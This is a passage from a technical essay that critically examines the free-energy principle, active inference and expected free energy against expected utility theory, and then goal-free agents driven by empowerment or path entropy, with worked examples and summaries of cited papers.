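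A more popular method scores actions by their expected free energy. In Gottwald and Braun's simulations of an agent moving around a grid, the different methods led to very different behaviour. The principle "act to make your predictions true" therefore does not by itself determine which action an agent should choose, because it does not specify how to weigh an outcome's desirability against its likelihood.

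### The dark room

One objection to the free-energy principle is that if animals minimise surprise, it seems they should find a dark, silent room and stay there, since nothing unexpected would happen to them. Friston discussed this objection with the information theorist Chris Thornton and the philosopher Andy Clark in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (2012), which is written as a conversation. They answer that surprise depends on the animal's own model, so an animal that expects food, light and company would find the dark room very surprising.

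Suppose an animal's model gives darkness a probability of 1% and divides the other 99% equally among eight daytime scenes. Every hour in the dark room has a surprise of 6.64 bits. An animal that wanders at random among the eight scenes averages 3.01 bits an hour, even though the next scene is unpredictable. The room is more surprising despite having zero entropy because it diverges so much from the model. The objection therefore fails if the animal's model is fixed, but it succeeds if the animal can adjust its model to its circumstances, because after long enough in the dark it would expect darkness and have almost no surprise.

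The answer thus relies on expectations that evidence cannot remove. A hungry animal in a hard winter may have good reason to predict that it will find no food, yet under the theory it searches because it expects to eat. Mathematically, such an expectation is a preference, because minimising average surprise under fixed probabilities is the cross-entropy objective. By Wentworth's construction, the answer also does not limit what an animal could want.

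Zekun Sun and Chaz Firestone made a similar complaint in *The Dark Room Problem* (2020), arguing that a theory explains little if it can account for any behaviour by adding a suitable prediction. One could answer this by measuring the expectations independently, for instance by recording how often members of a species are in each state. This works well for body temperature, since a healthy animal is nearly always at the temperature it seeks, but badly for rare goals. A Pacific salmon swims a long way upstream to spawn, yet spawning takes up a tiny share of its time because it happens in a single season at the very end of its life. A defender who replies that spawning is highly probable for a salmon of that age in that river has not explained why salmon spawn, because biologists learn that probability by watching them do it.

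### One state or two

Philosophers often distinguish beliefs from desires by asking what should change when they fail to match the world. Someone who believes there is coffee in the cupboard and finds none should change the belief, while someone who wants coffee there should go to the shop. If a single state were both the belief and the desire, a person who found the cupboard empty should both change that state and go to the shop.

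The philosopher Colin Klein argued in *What do predictive coders want?* (2018) that the dark-room problem is serious for theories that explain the mind purely by prediction. He found their solutions either at odds with the evidence or impossible to compute. He thought Friston's principle might escape the problem, but only as a highly idealised model that is literally false of real animals. Clark defended the predictive account in *Beyond Desire?* (2020), arguing that the brain can use predictions in several different roles and that people can still speak truly of what they believe and want.

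Clark is right that one kind of state could serve as both belief and desire, but an agent still needs a separate state for each. The lizard in the cellar has to represent both that it will probably stay cold and that it should look for a way out, and a single probability for "warm" cannot be both low and high. The models that Gottwald and Braun examined meet this requirement by starting with a world-model and a separate target. Active inference therefore still needs desires, although it writes them in a different notation.

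### The charge of tautology

Steven Byrnes (2023), in *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle*, accepts that the human cortex probably makes predictions and learns from its errors, a hypothesis that experiments could refute. He objects to Friston's principle as a theory of the whole brain because it follows from premises about bodily integrity, so anyone can derive its consequences directly from those premises. He grants that tautologies can be useful, citing Noether's theorem, which connects symmetries in physics with conserved quantities and which physicists would keep encountering even if they tried to avoid it. But he has yet to see a claim about how the brain computes that is easier to explain with the free-energy principle than without it.

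Byrnes's main example is a thermostat. An engineer who thinks of it as a feedback controller can quickly say what happens if its spring sticks, or if two thermostats must both call for heat before the heater starts. Byrnes expects that someone who thinks of it as "predicting" a constant temperature would struggle. Calling this prediction also groups the thermostat with a weather-forecasting computer, although only the computer produces a signal meant to match a different, later signal. He adds that learning to predict and learning to act need different algorithms, because what actually happened shows what the right forecast would have been, but it doesn't show which other action would have worked.

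*A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle* (2023) treats generality as the principle's main value, because the principle provides one vocabulary for brains, bacteria and machines. The reply grants that perception and action usually run on separate algorithms but argues that researchers also need to study how the two work together. It defends the claim that "Goals are just beliefs about the future" as a way to clear up confusion about agency. Its main evidence is DishBrain, an experiment in which researchers connected cultured neurons to a simulated game of Pong. They used ideas from active inference to design the feedback and found apparent learning within five minutes of play.

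DishBrain is evidence that the theory can inspire a good experiment, which is more than Byrnes grants, but it is not evidence for the principle. The experiment tested a specific hypothesis about how neurons respond to feedback. If the neurons had failed to learn, they would still have been a persisting system, and the principle would still have applied to them. The reply is close to Byrnes on this point, since it recommends treating active inference as a theory that the principle inspired but does not imply, and calls the usual argument from one to the other unconvincing. Byrnes's thermostat example shows only that the vocabulary is unhelpful for simple controllers. The vocabulary's usefulness for brains depends on whether it leads to predictions that researchers would otherwise have missed.

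### Does the derivation work?

In *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020) showed that the conclusion of Friston's original argument does not follow from its premises. They found that his work defines a Markov blanket in two ways, either as a boundary that prevents the inside and outside from directly influencing each other, or as one that makes them statistically independent once the blanket's state is known. They used small systems with four variables to prove that neither condition implies the other. For example, influence that travels through the blanket over time can leave the two sides correlated even if neither directly influences the other.

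Biehl and colleagues also gave counterexamples to the central lemma, which says that one can rewrite the system's dynamics as minimising a free energy whose beliefs depend only on the internal states. Sometimes no such free energy exists, and even when one does, the beliefs can be arbitrarily far from the correct Bayesian ones. Later versions of the theory replace the actual internal state with its most likely value given the blanket. As Biehl and colleagues point out, the blanket fully determines that value, so it is unclear in what sense the inside of the system holds the beliefs.

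Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2021), in *Some Interesting Observations on the Free Energy Principle*, replied that some of the criticisms were correct but that none of them refutes the principle. They restricted it to systems in which the blanket arises from sparse connections, and agreed that earlier papers had not made this explicit. They found the possible gap between actual and correct beliefs unremarkable, because free energy only has to be an upper bound on surprise. The restriction repairs part of the argument. The point about the bound is true, but it does not justify describing these systems as making inferences, since their "beliefs" may be wrong by any amount.

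In *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021) examined how often the principle's conditions hold in the simplest suitable systems, which have linear dynamics and weak connections. They found that the conditions hold only for a very narrow range of settings, which require a symmetry between perception and action that would be highly unusual in a living thing. They also criticised a step that uses the average movement of a system in a given blanket state to predict how its average state will change, because the average movement ignores the system's history. By analogy, knowing that a population's behaviour maximises the number of surviving offspring on average is little help in predicting what any one animal will do next.

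Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022) replied in *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima* that the critics had misunderstood how surprise and free energy reach their minima, though they credited the critique with advancing the field. In a second reply, *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle*, Sakthivadivel (2022) accepted two of the main derivations as largely correct and conjectured that a version based on whole paths through time, instead of momentary states, would avoid the difficulty. Friston and others have since developed such a version.

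Jelle Bruineberg and colleagues made the most philosophical of these criticisms in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (2022). The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced Markov blankets as a property of statistical models, where they show which variables a researcher can ignore. Bruineberg and colleagues argue that Friston's followers go from this harmless use to claiming that blankets are real boundaries between organisms and their surroundings. A blanket in a model depends on which variables the modeller chose, so it doesn't by itself show that an organism has such a boundary.

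### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

Pearson (2026), in *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray–Scott Spots?*, tested the blanket condition directly. He simulated a chemical reaction that forms spots which grow, divide, compete and die, and measured how much information the inside of a spot gives about its surroundings. This was 0.075 nats without any blanket and rose to 0.130 when he used the flow of chemicals across the boundary as the blanket. The flow depends on the difference between the two sides, so knowing the flow and the inside reveals something about the outside. Using the concentrations at the boundary instead reduced the figure only to 0.061.

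A band of the surrounding fluid about as thick as the spot's radius was enough to act as a blanket, leaving at most 0.005 nats of shared information between the spot and the fluid beyond the band. But when Pearson drew circles of the same size around patches with no spot in them, an even thinner band was enough. This supports the defenders' claim that systems with short-range connections have blankets, as long as the blankets can be thick. It also means that a blanket is poor evidence of an organism, and even weaker evidence of inference. Pearson tested only one chemical system and used averages for the inside and outside, so his result does not rule out a thin blanket defined in some other way.

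Supporters have meanwhile changed the principle's foundations. *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience* (2024), a doctoral thesis by one of Friston's collaborators, describes the principle as "a physicist's intuition" that still lacked rigorous foundations when the work began. De Vries reports that Beck and Ramstead rederived the main result in 2025 without Friston's physical assumptions, by combining a Markov blanket with a rule for choosing the least committal probability distribution over paths, given what is known. In this version the principle is a rule for describing systems, which makes it easier to defend but less informative about any system's goals.

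Other theorists use the free-energy principle's tools without making its larger claim. *A Matter of Time* (2026), a theory of agency, uses Markov blankets and active inference only as "derived redescriptions" of organisms whose agency it explains in other ways. *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* (2026) still identifies generality as the central criticism of Friston's principle.

Active inference can still be used as a method despite all of these objections. Biehl and colleagues note that their counterexamples do not affect models that simply assume an agent minimises free energy. But modellers who make that assumption can no longer justify it by saying that everything that persists must minimise free energy. They have to show instead that the resulting model predicts or produces good choices.

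## Expected free energy and the claim that it contains expected utility

To plan with active inference, an agent needs a score for actions whose results lie in the future. Variational free energy doesn't supply one, because it measures how well a belief fits an observation the agent has already made. Friston and his collaborators instead use expected free energy, which favours actions that lead to observations the target distribution makes probable and actions that reduce the agent's uncertainty about hidden states. Several of them regard expected utility theory as a special case of choosing actions by expected free energy.

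### Two forms of one score

Suppose that action $a$ leads to a hidden state $s$ with probability $P(s\mid a)$, that the state produces an observation $o$ with probability $P(o\mid s)$, and that a target distribution $Q(o)$ encodes the goal. In one standard form, expected free energy is the sum of two costs:

$$G(a)=KL\big(P(o\mid a)\,\|\,Q(o)\big)+\sum_s P(s\mid a)\,H\big(P(o\mid s)\big).$$

The divergence is called risk. The other term, ambiguity, is how unpredictable observations would still be if the agent knew the state. *Active Inference as a Model of Agency* (Da Costa, Tenka and colleagues, 2024) illustrates its effect with a person who has lost their keys at night and searches first under a streetlight, where they can see whether the keys are there. The agent picks the action with the lowest $G$, and the score of a sequence of actions is the sum of $G$ over its steps.

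Wei (2024), in *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs*, gives the other form, which is the more common one:

$$G(a)=-\sum_o P(o\mid a)\ln Q(o)-I(a),\qquad I(a)=\sum_o P(o\mid a)\,KL\big(P(s\mid o,a)\,\|\,P(s\mid a)\big).$$

The average of $\ln Q(o)$ is the action's extrinsic value. $I(a)$ is the information gain, the average distance between the agent's beliefs about the state with and without the observation.

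The two forms are equal because risk is the average code length minus the entropy of the observation, and information gain is that entropy minus the ambiguity. Risk plus ambiguity therefore equals average code length minus information gain. In the lizard example, the "warm" signal has probability 0.76. If the target gives it a probability of 0.9, the risk is 0.08 nats and the ambiguity is 0.36, for a sum of 0.44. The average code length is 0.63 and the information gain is 0.19, for a difference of 0.44.

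This agreement requires exact Bayesian beliefs, observations that depend on the action only through the state, and a target over observations. Many modellers put the target over states instead and measure risk as $KL(P(s\mid a)\,\|\,Q(s))$. Champion, Bowman and colleagues (2024), in *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, show that this version is only an upper bound on the version with a target over observations, and only if the target links states to observations in the same way as the world-model. They add that minimising the bound also minimises the score, but a bound can rank actions differently from the score it bounds. For example, if a lizard's sensor is broken and always reads "warm", the version with a target over observations scores sun and shade equally. The version with a target over states still gives a better score to whichever brings the lizard's body closer to its target temperature.

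Requiring the targets over states and observations to match also limits which preferences an agent can have. Champion and colleagues take a sensor that reads correctly 60% of the time in each of two states, and an agent that wants one of the readings 80% of the time. Solving for the matching target over states gives 2 and −1, which can't be probabilities. No mixture of the two states can produce that reading more than 60% of the time, so the matching requirement rules out this preference, while a utility function over readings would allow it.

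### Where expected utility sits in the formula

The extrinsic value alone is expected utility with $u(o)=\ln Q(o)$, by the translation Wentworth used. Expected free energy therefore ranks actions the same way as this expected utility when they all offer the same information gain, and can rank them differently when they don't.

If the agent can see the state directly, the ambiguity is zero and only the risk remains. *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (Da Costa, Sajid, Friston and colleagues, 2020) defines expected free energy in this setting as the KL divergence of the predicted states from the target. This is the divergence objective, with the same preference for mixtures. The information gain then equals the entropy of the outcome, because seeing the outcome removes all uncertainty about it.

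### What the special-case claim says

Friston, Giovanni Pezzulo and Thomas Parr have called active inference "richer than the common optimization objectives" of economics and reinforcement learning. Da Costa and colleagues wrote in 2024 that it "englobes the principles of expected utility theory". They argue that extrinsic value is expected utility, so active inference reduces to expected utility theory when one ignores information gain.

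The claim that expected free energy contains expected utility is correct as a description of the formula, but it establishes little, because expected utility plus any bonus contains expected utility in the same sense. An agent that uses the whole score still makes choices that no expected-utility maximiser would make.

The 2020 paper offers a more exact result. If the target puts all its probability on the courses of events with the highest reward, active inference selects actions that maximise reward. The standard method, which scores fixed sequences of actions, can guarantee this only when planning one step ahead. For longer plans, the agent needs "sophisticated inference", a recursive method in which later actions depend on what has happened by then. The result concerns the limit of a very sharp target, where the divergence objective also reduces to expected utility. It does not cover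 agents with softer targets, which are the usual case in active inference.

The 2024 paper also claims that active inference is universal, meaning that any reinforcement-learning agent that meets its physical assumptions can be redescribed as an active inference agent. Its main assumption is that agents are "precise", which means that the full course of events outside the agent determines what the agent observes and does. The paper then interprets the probability of each course of events, given the past, as the agent's preference for it. Because each course of events is compatible with only one sequence of actions, its probability equals the probability of those actions times the probability of the course of events given those actions. The risk of a sequence of actions is therefore minus the logarithm of the probability that the agent takes it, so saying that the agent tends to minimise risk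 means only that it tends to take the actions it is most likely to take.

On this reading, a person who usually trips on a certain step prefers to trip. Hafner and colleagues acknowledged the same problem for targets inferred from behaviour. If outside events determine every observation, the ambiguity is always zero, so the derivation does not support including the ambiguity term, which distinguishes the score from the divergence objective.

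### Two mazes

Kuhn (2025), in *Addressing the Subsumption Thesis*, tests the claim on two examples that its supporters had used to show the limits of expected utility. Both use a T-shaped maze with a reward in one arm and a punishment in the other. The agent has two moves and doesn't know which arm holds the reward, but a cue at the bottom of the maze shows which one does.

The first maze comes from a 2022 chapter by Noor Sajid, Da Costa, Parr and Friston, and the agent in it cannot leave an arm after entering it. The chapter describes an expected-utility agent as indifferent to the cue, but Kuhn points out that such an agent compares whole lotteries. With a reward of 1 and a punishment of −1, picking an arm blindly has an expected utility of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0. Going to the cue and then to the correct arm has an expected utility of 1, so the agent goes to the cue.

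In the second maze, from the 2024 paper, the agent can correct a mistake. Each move in the good arm pays \$1,000, and each move in the bad arm loses \$1,000. Checking the cue first and then going to the good arm yields \$1,000 for certain. Choosing an arm without the cue yields \$2,000 if the choice is right, and nothing if it is wrong, because the agent loses \$1,000 and then recovers it. (The paper lists three equally likely totals, which doesn't fit a maze with two arms.) The two strategies have the same expected payoff, and Da Costa and colleagues note that most people choose the cue.

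A risk-averse expected-utility maximiser also chooses the cue. Kuhn measures payoffs in thousands and defines utility as the payoff raised to a power $c$. With $c=0.5$, the cue has an expected utility of 1 and the gamble 0.71. Only the risk-neutral agent, with $c=1$, is indifferent. Da Costa and colleagues concede in an appendix that counting the loss as −1,001 would make a reward maximiser behave like their active inference agent, but they object that nobody can say whether the right figure is −1,001 or −1,005.

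The comparison also uses a weak baseline. Every first move has an expected immediate reward of zero, so the reward maximiser picks one at random and stays where it is a quarter of the time. An agent that planned both moves would never stay, because it would then have to guess on its last move.

The active inference agent's caution is hard to derive from its expected free energy. In the target distribution, the reward's log-probability is 1,000 nats above that of a neutral location, and the punishment's is 1,000 nats below. An unexplored arm therefore has the same average log-probability as the cue. Going to either one first reveals where the reward is and lets the agent collect it on the second move. The two plans therefore have equal expected free energy, just as they have equal expected payoffs for the risk-neutral agent.

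### Who may reshape the goal

In Kuhn's example, a paraglider chooses between two mountains. The path up the lower one, which is 1 kilometre high, succeeds with probability 0.6, and the path up the taller one, at 1.5 kilometres, succeeds with probability 0.4. Failure on either path leaves the paraglider in a chasm at height 0. Both options have an expected height of 0.6 kilometres and an entropy of 0.67 nats, so an active inference agent whose target comes from the heights is indifferent. An expected-utility maximiser with $c=0.5$ prefers the lower mountain, valuing it at 0.60 and the taller at 0.49. With $c=2$ it prefers the taller, valuing it at 0.90 and the lower at 0.60.

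A modeller could build the target from the square root of the height, and the active inference agent would then choose the lower mountain too, so this isn't yet a counterexample. Kuhn doubts that the theory permits this, because a personal utility function seems to him to conflict with deriving goals from physics.

Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025), in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, write that the modeller generally has to specify the target in advance, because active inference agents cannot learn what they should do. They compared four targets for agents crossing a three-by-three grid from corner to corner, with ten agents for each target. Each target was either concentrated on one square or spread over several, and it included either only the destination or an intermediate goal for each step. With concentrated intermediate goals, all ten agents reached the destination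 in every episode from the eighth onwards. Agents given only the destination made more mistakes but found all six shortest paths.

If modellers may reshape the target, the extrinsic term can represent any utility function over finitely many outcomes, and Kuhn's paraglider poses no difficulty. But then Da Costa and colleagues can no longer object to tuning, since choosing between log-probabilities of −1,001 and −1,005 is itself tuning. Reshaping the target also cannot remove the preference for mixtures under full observation, unless the target allows only one outcome.

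### A bridge through information costs

After showing where the theories differ, Kuhn asks what must be added to expected utility to get active inference. He starts with Ortega and Braun's information-cost free energy but applies the information penalty to the probabilities of outcomes instead of choices. The solution multiplies each outcome's probability under an action by $e^{\beta U}$ and rescales the results to sum to one. Kuhn adopts this as a target distribution and assumes that it is the same for every action. Substituting it back into the objective gives the divergence objective, which equals expected free energy under full observation.

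The bridge depends heavily on the assumption, because the solution itself, $P(s\mid a)\,e^{\beta U(s)}/Z$, depends on the action, and so does $Z$. Without the assumption, the value of an action is $\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\sum_s P(s\mid a)\,e^{\beta U(s)}$, the risk-seeking formula from control as inference. For the paraglider with $\beta=1$ and utility equal to height, this gives 0.71 for the lower mountain and 0.87 for the taller, whereas the active inference agent is indifferent between them. The bridge is therefore exact for an agent that already has a fixed target, but a limit on information processing does not by itself give the agent one.

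Kuhn finds that under partial observation, the bounded agent and the active inference agent minimise different scores, even for a fixed target. The bounded agent minimises risk alone, while the active inference agent minimises risk plus ambiguity, which is the average entropy of observations given the state. The active inference agent therefore avoids unclear observations, and the bounded agent is indifferent to them.

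### Information for use and information for its own sake

Expected utility theory already explains why agents seek information. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that an expected-utility maximiser never expects to lose by looking at free evidence before it chooses. If it looks, it can pick the best action for each possible observation:

$$\sum_o P(o)\max_a E[U\mid a,o]\;\ge\;\max_a\sum_o P(o)\,E[U\mid a,o].$$

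The right-hand side is the value of choosing without looking. The left is at least as large because the agent could always ignore the evidence. It is strictly larger only if some observation would lead the agent to a better choice. The theorem assumes that the agent updates by Bayes' rule and that looking has no other effect on the outcome.

Wei applies a similar idea, due to Ronald Howard, to agents that act repeatedly. He compares the best planner with a "naive" one that plans as if it will never learn from future observations, and defines the value of information as the difference in their expected rewards. In the first maze, the naive planner expects 0 and the best planner 1, so the cue is worth 1. Its value rises to 1,000 if the stakes rise to 1,000, and falls to 0 if nothing is at stake, but its information gain is $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats, in all three cases.

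Wei shows that the standard active inference planner is the naive planner with a bonus for information gain, and proves a bound on how much reward it loses compared with the best planner. He concludes that expected free energy approximates the best reward-seeking policy. This is nearly the reverse of the special-case claim, because it treats the bonus as a substitute for a calculation that expected utility theory already requires. For an ordinary reward maximiser, knowing more never lowers the value of its situation. Wei shows that this can fail when the bonus is added, so an agent may be "distracted" from its task by things to learn. A planner that foresees how it will use an observation doesn't need the bonus, which would reward the same information twice.

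Suppose an agent can pay to look at a fair coin under a cup, and nothing it wants depends on how the coin landed. It can observe heads, tails or an unlifted cup, and the target distribution gives each a probability of one third. Looking and not looking have the same extrinsic value, so the corresponding expected-utility maximiser pays nothing to look. Looking gains $\ln 2$ nats of information, so the active inference agent will give up to $\ln 2$ nats of extrinsic value to do it. If each extra dollar doubles an outcome's target probability, this agent will pay nearly a dollar to look, and nearly a dollar more for each new toss.

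Whether looking has an advantage depends on how the modeller describes the coin. If the coin is part of the hidden state, looking reduces uncertainty about that state. If the modeller treats the result as noise in the agent's vision, the agent learns nothing about the state by looking, and $\ln 2$ of extra ambiguity cancels the reduction in risk. The table gives the advantage of looking over not looking, in nats.

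| Rule | Coin as hidden state | Coin as noise |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 0 | 0 |
| Risk alone, as in Kuhn's bounded agent | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Expected free energy | 0.69 | 0 |

The result also depends on what the agent is indifferent between. The coin and cup together have four states: heads or tails, with the cup lifted or not. A target that gives these states equal probability assigns one half to seeing the unlifted cup and one quarter each to seeing heads and seeing tails. Under this target, the extrinsic value of looking is $\ln 2$ lower than that of not looking. This exactly offsets the information gain, so the agent would pay nothing to look.

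A defender can say that curiosity is sensible because nobody knows in advance which facts will matter. The bonus also gives an animal another reason to leave the dark room. But an expected-utility maximiser with a long enough horizon already takes into account any chance that the coin will matter later. It values facts more when they are more likely to be useful, whereas the bonus gives the same weight to every nat of information.

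### Where the formula comes from

Supporters often present expected free energy as variational free energy applied to the future, which would give the bonus a principled origin. Beren Millidge, Alexander Tschantz and Christopher Buckley examined this derivation in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* (2021). The difficulty is visible in the algebra. Take the variational free energy of a future observation and replace the world-model with a target that combines $Q(o)$ with the agent's own updated beliefs about the state. If the agent updates its belief correctly after the observation, the free energy is $-\ln Q(o)$. Its average over future observations is

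$$-\sum_o P(o\mid a)\ln Q(o),$$

which is the cross-entropy objective, and therefore expected utility. To obtain expected free energy, one has to replace the updated belief $P(s\mid o,a)$ in the numerator by the belief held before the observation, $P(s\mid a)$. This substitution subtracts exactly the information gain. The most direct extension of variational free energy to the future therefore has no bonus for information, and the bonus needs a separate justification.

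Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley proposed the free energy of the expected future as an alternative to expected free energy. It measures how far the joint distribution of predicted states and observations diverges from a target joint distribution. Kuhn's bridge leads to this objective when the agent can only partially observe the state.

Champion and colleagues looked for one definition from which all the published forms would follow. Starting from risk over observations plus ambiguity, they recover the form with information gain exactly and the forms based on states as upper bounds, but they know of no justification for that starting point. Risk over states plus ambiguity has a published justification, but only one other form follows from it, and it isn't the one with information gain. In a revised version of the paper, they add that the restriction on targets over observations disappears when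 each state produces its own distinct observation, but states are then fully observed and there is no ambiguity to justify.

### Planning as variational inference

Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries (2026), in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, change the world-model instead of the free energy. Besides the target, they add "epistemic priors" that make some plans and outcomes more probable in advance. These priors favour plans that could lead to many different states, states that produce clear observations, and observations from which the agent can learn about unknown features of its environment. Minimising ordinary variational free energy on the enlarged model is then the same as minimising the average expected free energy of the agent's plans plus a penalty for beliefs that depart from the world-model.

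The proof shows that one procedure can handle perception and planning. This doesn't mean an agent ought to value information, because the epistemic priors are not independent beliefs about the world. Their formulas contain the beliefs that the minimisation is supposed to find, and Nuijten and colleagues chose the priors so that the required terms would appear. An engineer could get a different bonus by choosing different priors.

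Nuijten and colleagues tested the method on three tasks. The first was a T-maze with a cue. In the second, the Reactivity Maze, a cue reveals which of two locations is the goal but then sends the agent to a random place, so the agent has to adapt its next move. The reward is 1 for the correct goal, −1 for the wrong one, and 0.33 for a safe alternative. In the third, DoorKey, the agent has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal while seeing only the nine squares around it. The table gives the percentage of successful episodes.

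| Method | T-maze | Reactivity Maze | DoorKey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target and epistemic priors | 100 | 100 | 89 |
| Target, with a correction for chance events | 52 | 17 | 89 |
| Target only | 48 | 0 | 4 |
| Standard expected free energy | 100 | 61 | not run |
| Sophisticated inference | 100 | 94 | not run |

The correction in the second row stops the planner from assuming that chance events will turn out in its favour, a known fault of control as inference. Neither method without epistemic priors visited the cue in either maze. In DoorKey, where the agent finds the information it needs as it moves around, the priors did not change the success rate. Agents with the priors took slightly longer, an average of 30.7 steps against 27.3 without them.

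The two mazes show that the bonus helps a planner that cannot foresee using the cue. The planner in the second row, which is Wei's naive planner, can make later moves depend on the agent's location but not on what the cue reveals, so it assigns the cue no value. The experiments do not include a planner that maximises expected reward and takes into account how it will respond to the cue. Such a planner would have to match the new method in both mazes, because the new method earned the highest possible reward in every episode.

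A second paper by Nuijten and de Vries, *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors* (2026), separates the desire for information from the ability to plan around it. They ran 100 episodes of the Reactivity Maze with slightly different settings. When an agent with epistemic priors could make its planned actions depend on future states and on the hidden goal, it visited the cue every time and reached the correct goal in 98% of episodes. With the same priors but planned actions that were independent of both, it still visited the cue every time but reached the correct goal in only 1% of episodes. An agent using standard expected free energy, which scores fixed sequences of actions, reached the correct goal in 12% of episodes, and one using sophisticated inference did so in 95%.

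Good's theorem would lead us to expect the drop from 98% to 1%, since evidence has value only for an agent that can act on it. Nuijten and de Vries also report that agents without epistemic priors ignored the cue even when their planned actions could depend on the hidden goal. But in their model, planned actions can depend on the goal whether or not the agent has visited the cue. A planner that assumes it will know the goal anyway has no reason to visit the cue, so the result doesn't show that maximising expected reward leaves an agent indifferent to evidence.

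## Agents driven by entropy or empowerment, with no stated goal

An agent that minimises expected free energy still needs a target distribution. Some researchers drop the target as well as the utility function. Their agents favour situations with many possible futures, and the researchers hope that foraging, balancing and escaping from predators will follow without anyone specifying them as goals.

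### Empowerment

Owning a corkscrew seems better than not owning one, even for someone with no bottle to open. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, use this example to motivate a measure that Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced in 2005. The empowerment of a state $s$ is the greatest mutual information that an agent could create between its actions $A$ and the state $S'$ that it later senses:

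$$\mathfrak{E}(s)=\max_{p(a)}\big[H(S'\mid s)-H(S'\mid A,s)\big].$$

The first entropy measures the variety of results, and the second measures how unpredictable the result remains once the action is known. An action here can be one move or a sequence of moves.

Suppose an agent at a crossing can move north, east, south or west, and each move leads to a different cell. If the agent chooses each move with equal probability, its next cell has an entropy of 2 bits. Knowing the move removes all of that entropy, so the crossing has an empowerment of 2 bits. In a dead end where every move leaves the agent in the same place, there is no entropy to remove, so the empowerment is zero. It is also zero on a floor so slippery that every move leads to a random one of the same four cells, because the next cell has 2 bits of entropy but knowing the move removes none of it.

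*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) points out that the probabilities $p(a)$ are only a device for scoring the state and don't describe what the agent will do. In the usual version, the agent moves to whichever next state has the highest empowerment. In a deterministic world, this is the state from which it can reach the largest number of distinguishable states. Salge and colleagues reproduce a map of a 100-cell maze in which five-move empowerment ranges from 3.46 to 5.52 bits, which corresponds to 11 to 46 reachable cells.

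Empowerment depends on what the agent can sense. When the agent can push a box and see it, empowerment is highest near the box, because the same final position of the agent can go with different positions of the box. Every cell has the same empowerment if the agent can push the box but not see it. Empowerment would also be equal everywhere if the agent had 100 moves, because it could reach any cell in the maze from any other. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods". In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026), the designer's choice of sensor determines which parts of the future the agent tries to control.

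In a given environment, the empowerment of each state is a fixed number. An agent that chooses the action with the highest expected empowerment therefore maximises expected utility, with empowerment as the utility of the next state. However, the agent has no goal that stays the same when the environment changes, because a change such as locking a door alters the utilities.

The logarithm makes empowerment a peculiar measure of preparedness. If a random cell will later be named as the agent's goal, the agent's chance of being able to reach it is proportional to the number of reachable cells. Empowerment therefore ranks positions correctly when the agent is certain which position it will get. But an even gamble between a position with 1 reachable cell and one with 16 has an average empowerment of 2 bits, the same as a guaranteed position with 4. The gamble gives access to 8.5 cells on average,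 so an agent that wanted the best chance of reaching the goal would choose it over the guaranteed position.

### Causal entropic forces

Wissner-Gross and Freer (2013), in *Causal Entropic Forces*, proposed a similar idea in the language of physics. They add a force that pushes a system towards states with more varied futures,

$$F(x)=T\,\nabla S(x),$$

where $S(x)$ is the entropy of the paths that could start from $x$ within a fixed time, and $T$ sets the strength of the force. Physics Today's *Simulated entropic force shows behavior analogous to intelligence* describes the results. A particle in a box moved to the centre, a pendulum on a sliding pivot swung upright, and other simple systems behaved in ways that resembled tool use and cooperation.

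Kappen (2013), in *Comment*, argues that the simplest of these results cannot come from the stated force. The entropy of a path is the sum of the entropies of its steps. If a fair coin decides whether a particle steps left or right, ten steps have an entropy of 10 bits wherever the particle starts, so the entropy produces no force. Kappen proves the same for any system with random noise that doesn't depend on the state, which includes the published examples. Walls that absorbed the particle would make the entropy depend on its starting position, but the behaviour would then come from the walls, and Wissner-Gross and Freer specify walls that the particle bounces off. Kappen allows that hidden variables might explain the tool-use and cooperation examples.

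*The entropic basis of collective behaviour* (2014) instead presents the principle as an assumption of maximum ignorance that gives every available future path the same probability, so the entropy is the logarithm of the number of paths. On a grid, a particle beside a wall has fewer available moves than one in the middle, so the push towards the centre returns, and it now depends on which moves the modeller counts as available.

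### The maximum occupancy principle

Rubén Moreno-Bote and his colleagues make the count of available moves central. Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2022), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, propose that agents try to fill the space of possible paths, and that food and safety matter only as means to keep moving. Their agent chooses the policy $\pi$ that maximises

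$$V_\pi(s)=E\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big(\alpha H(A\mid s_t)+\beta H(S'\mid s_t,a_t)\big)\Big].$$

The first entropy measures how varied the agent's actions are, and the second measures how unpredictable their results are. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how much each entropy counts, and $\gamma$, a number below one, makes later steps count for less. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues derive the formula from requirements on the "occupancy" gained by taking a path. The gain must be larger for less probable paths, vary smoothly with probability, and add up over successive steps on average. Only positive multiples of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the path's probability, meet these conditions.

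Most of their simulations use $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0$, which rewards only varied action. The best achievable value then satisfies

$$V(s)=\ln\sum_a \exp\Big(\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s')\Big),$$

and the agent takes each action with probability proportional to its term in the sum. A dead agent has one action, which is to stay dead, so its value satisfies $V=\gamma V$ and must be zero. Any state with a varied future has a positive value. The agent therefore avoids death without receiving a penalty for it.

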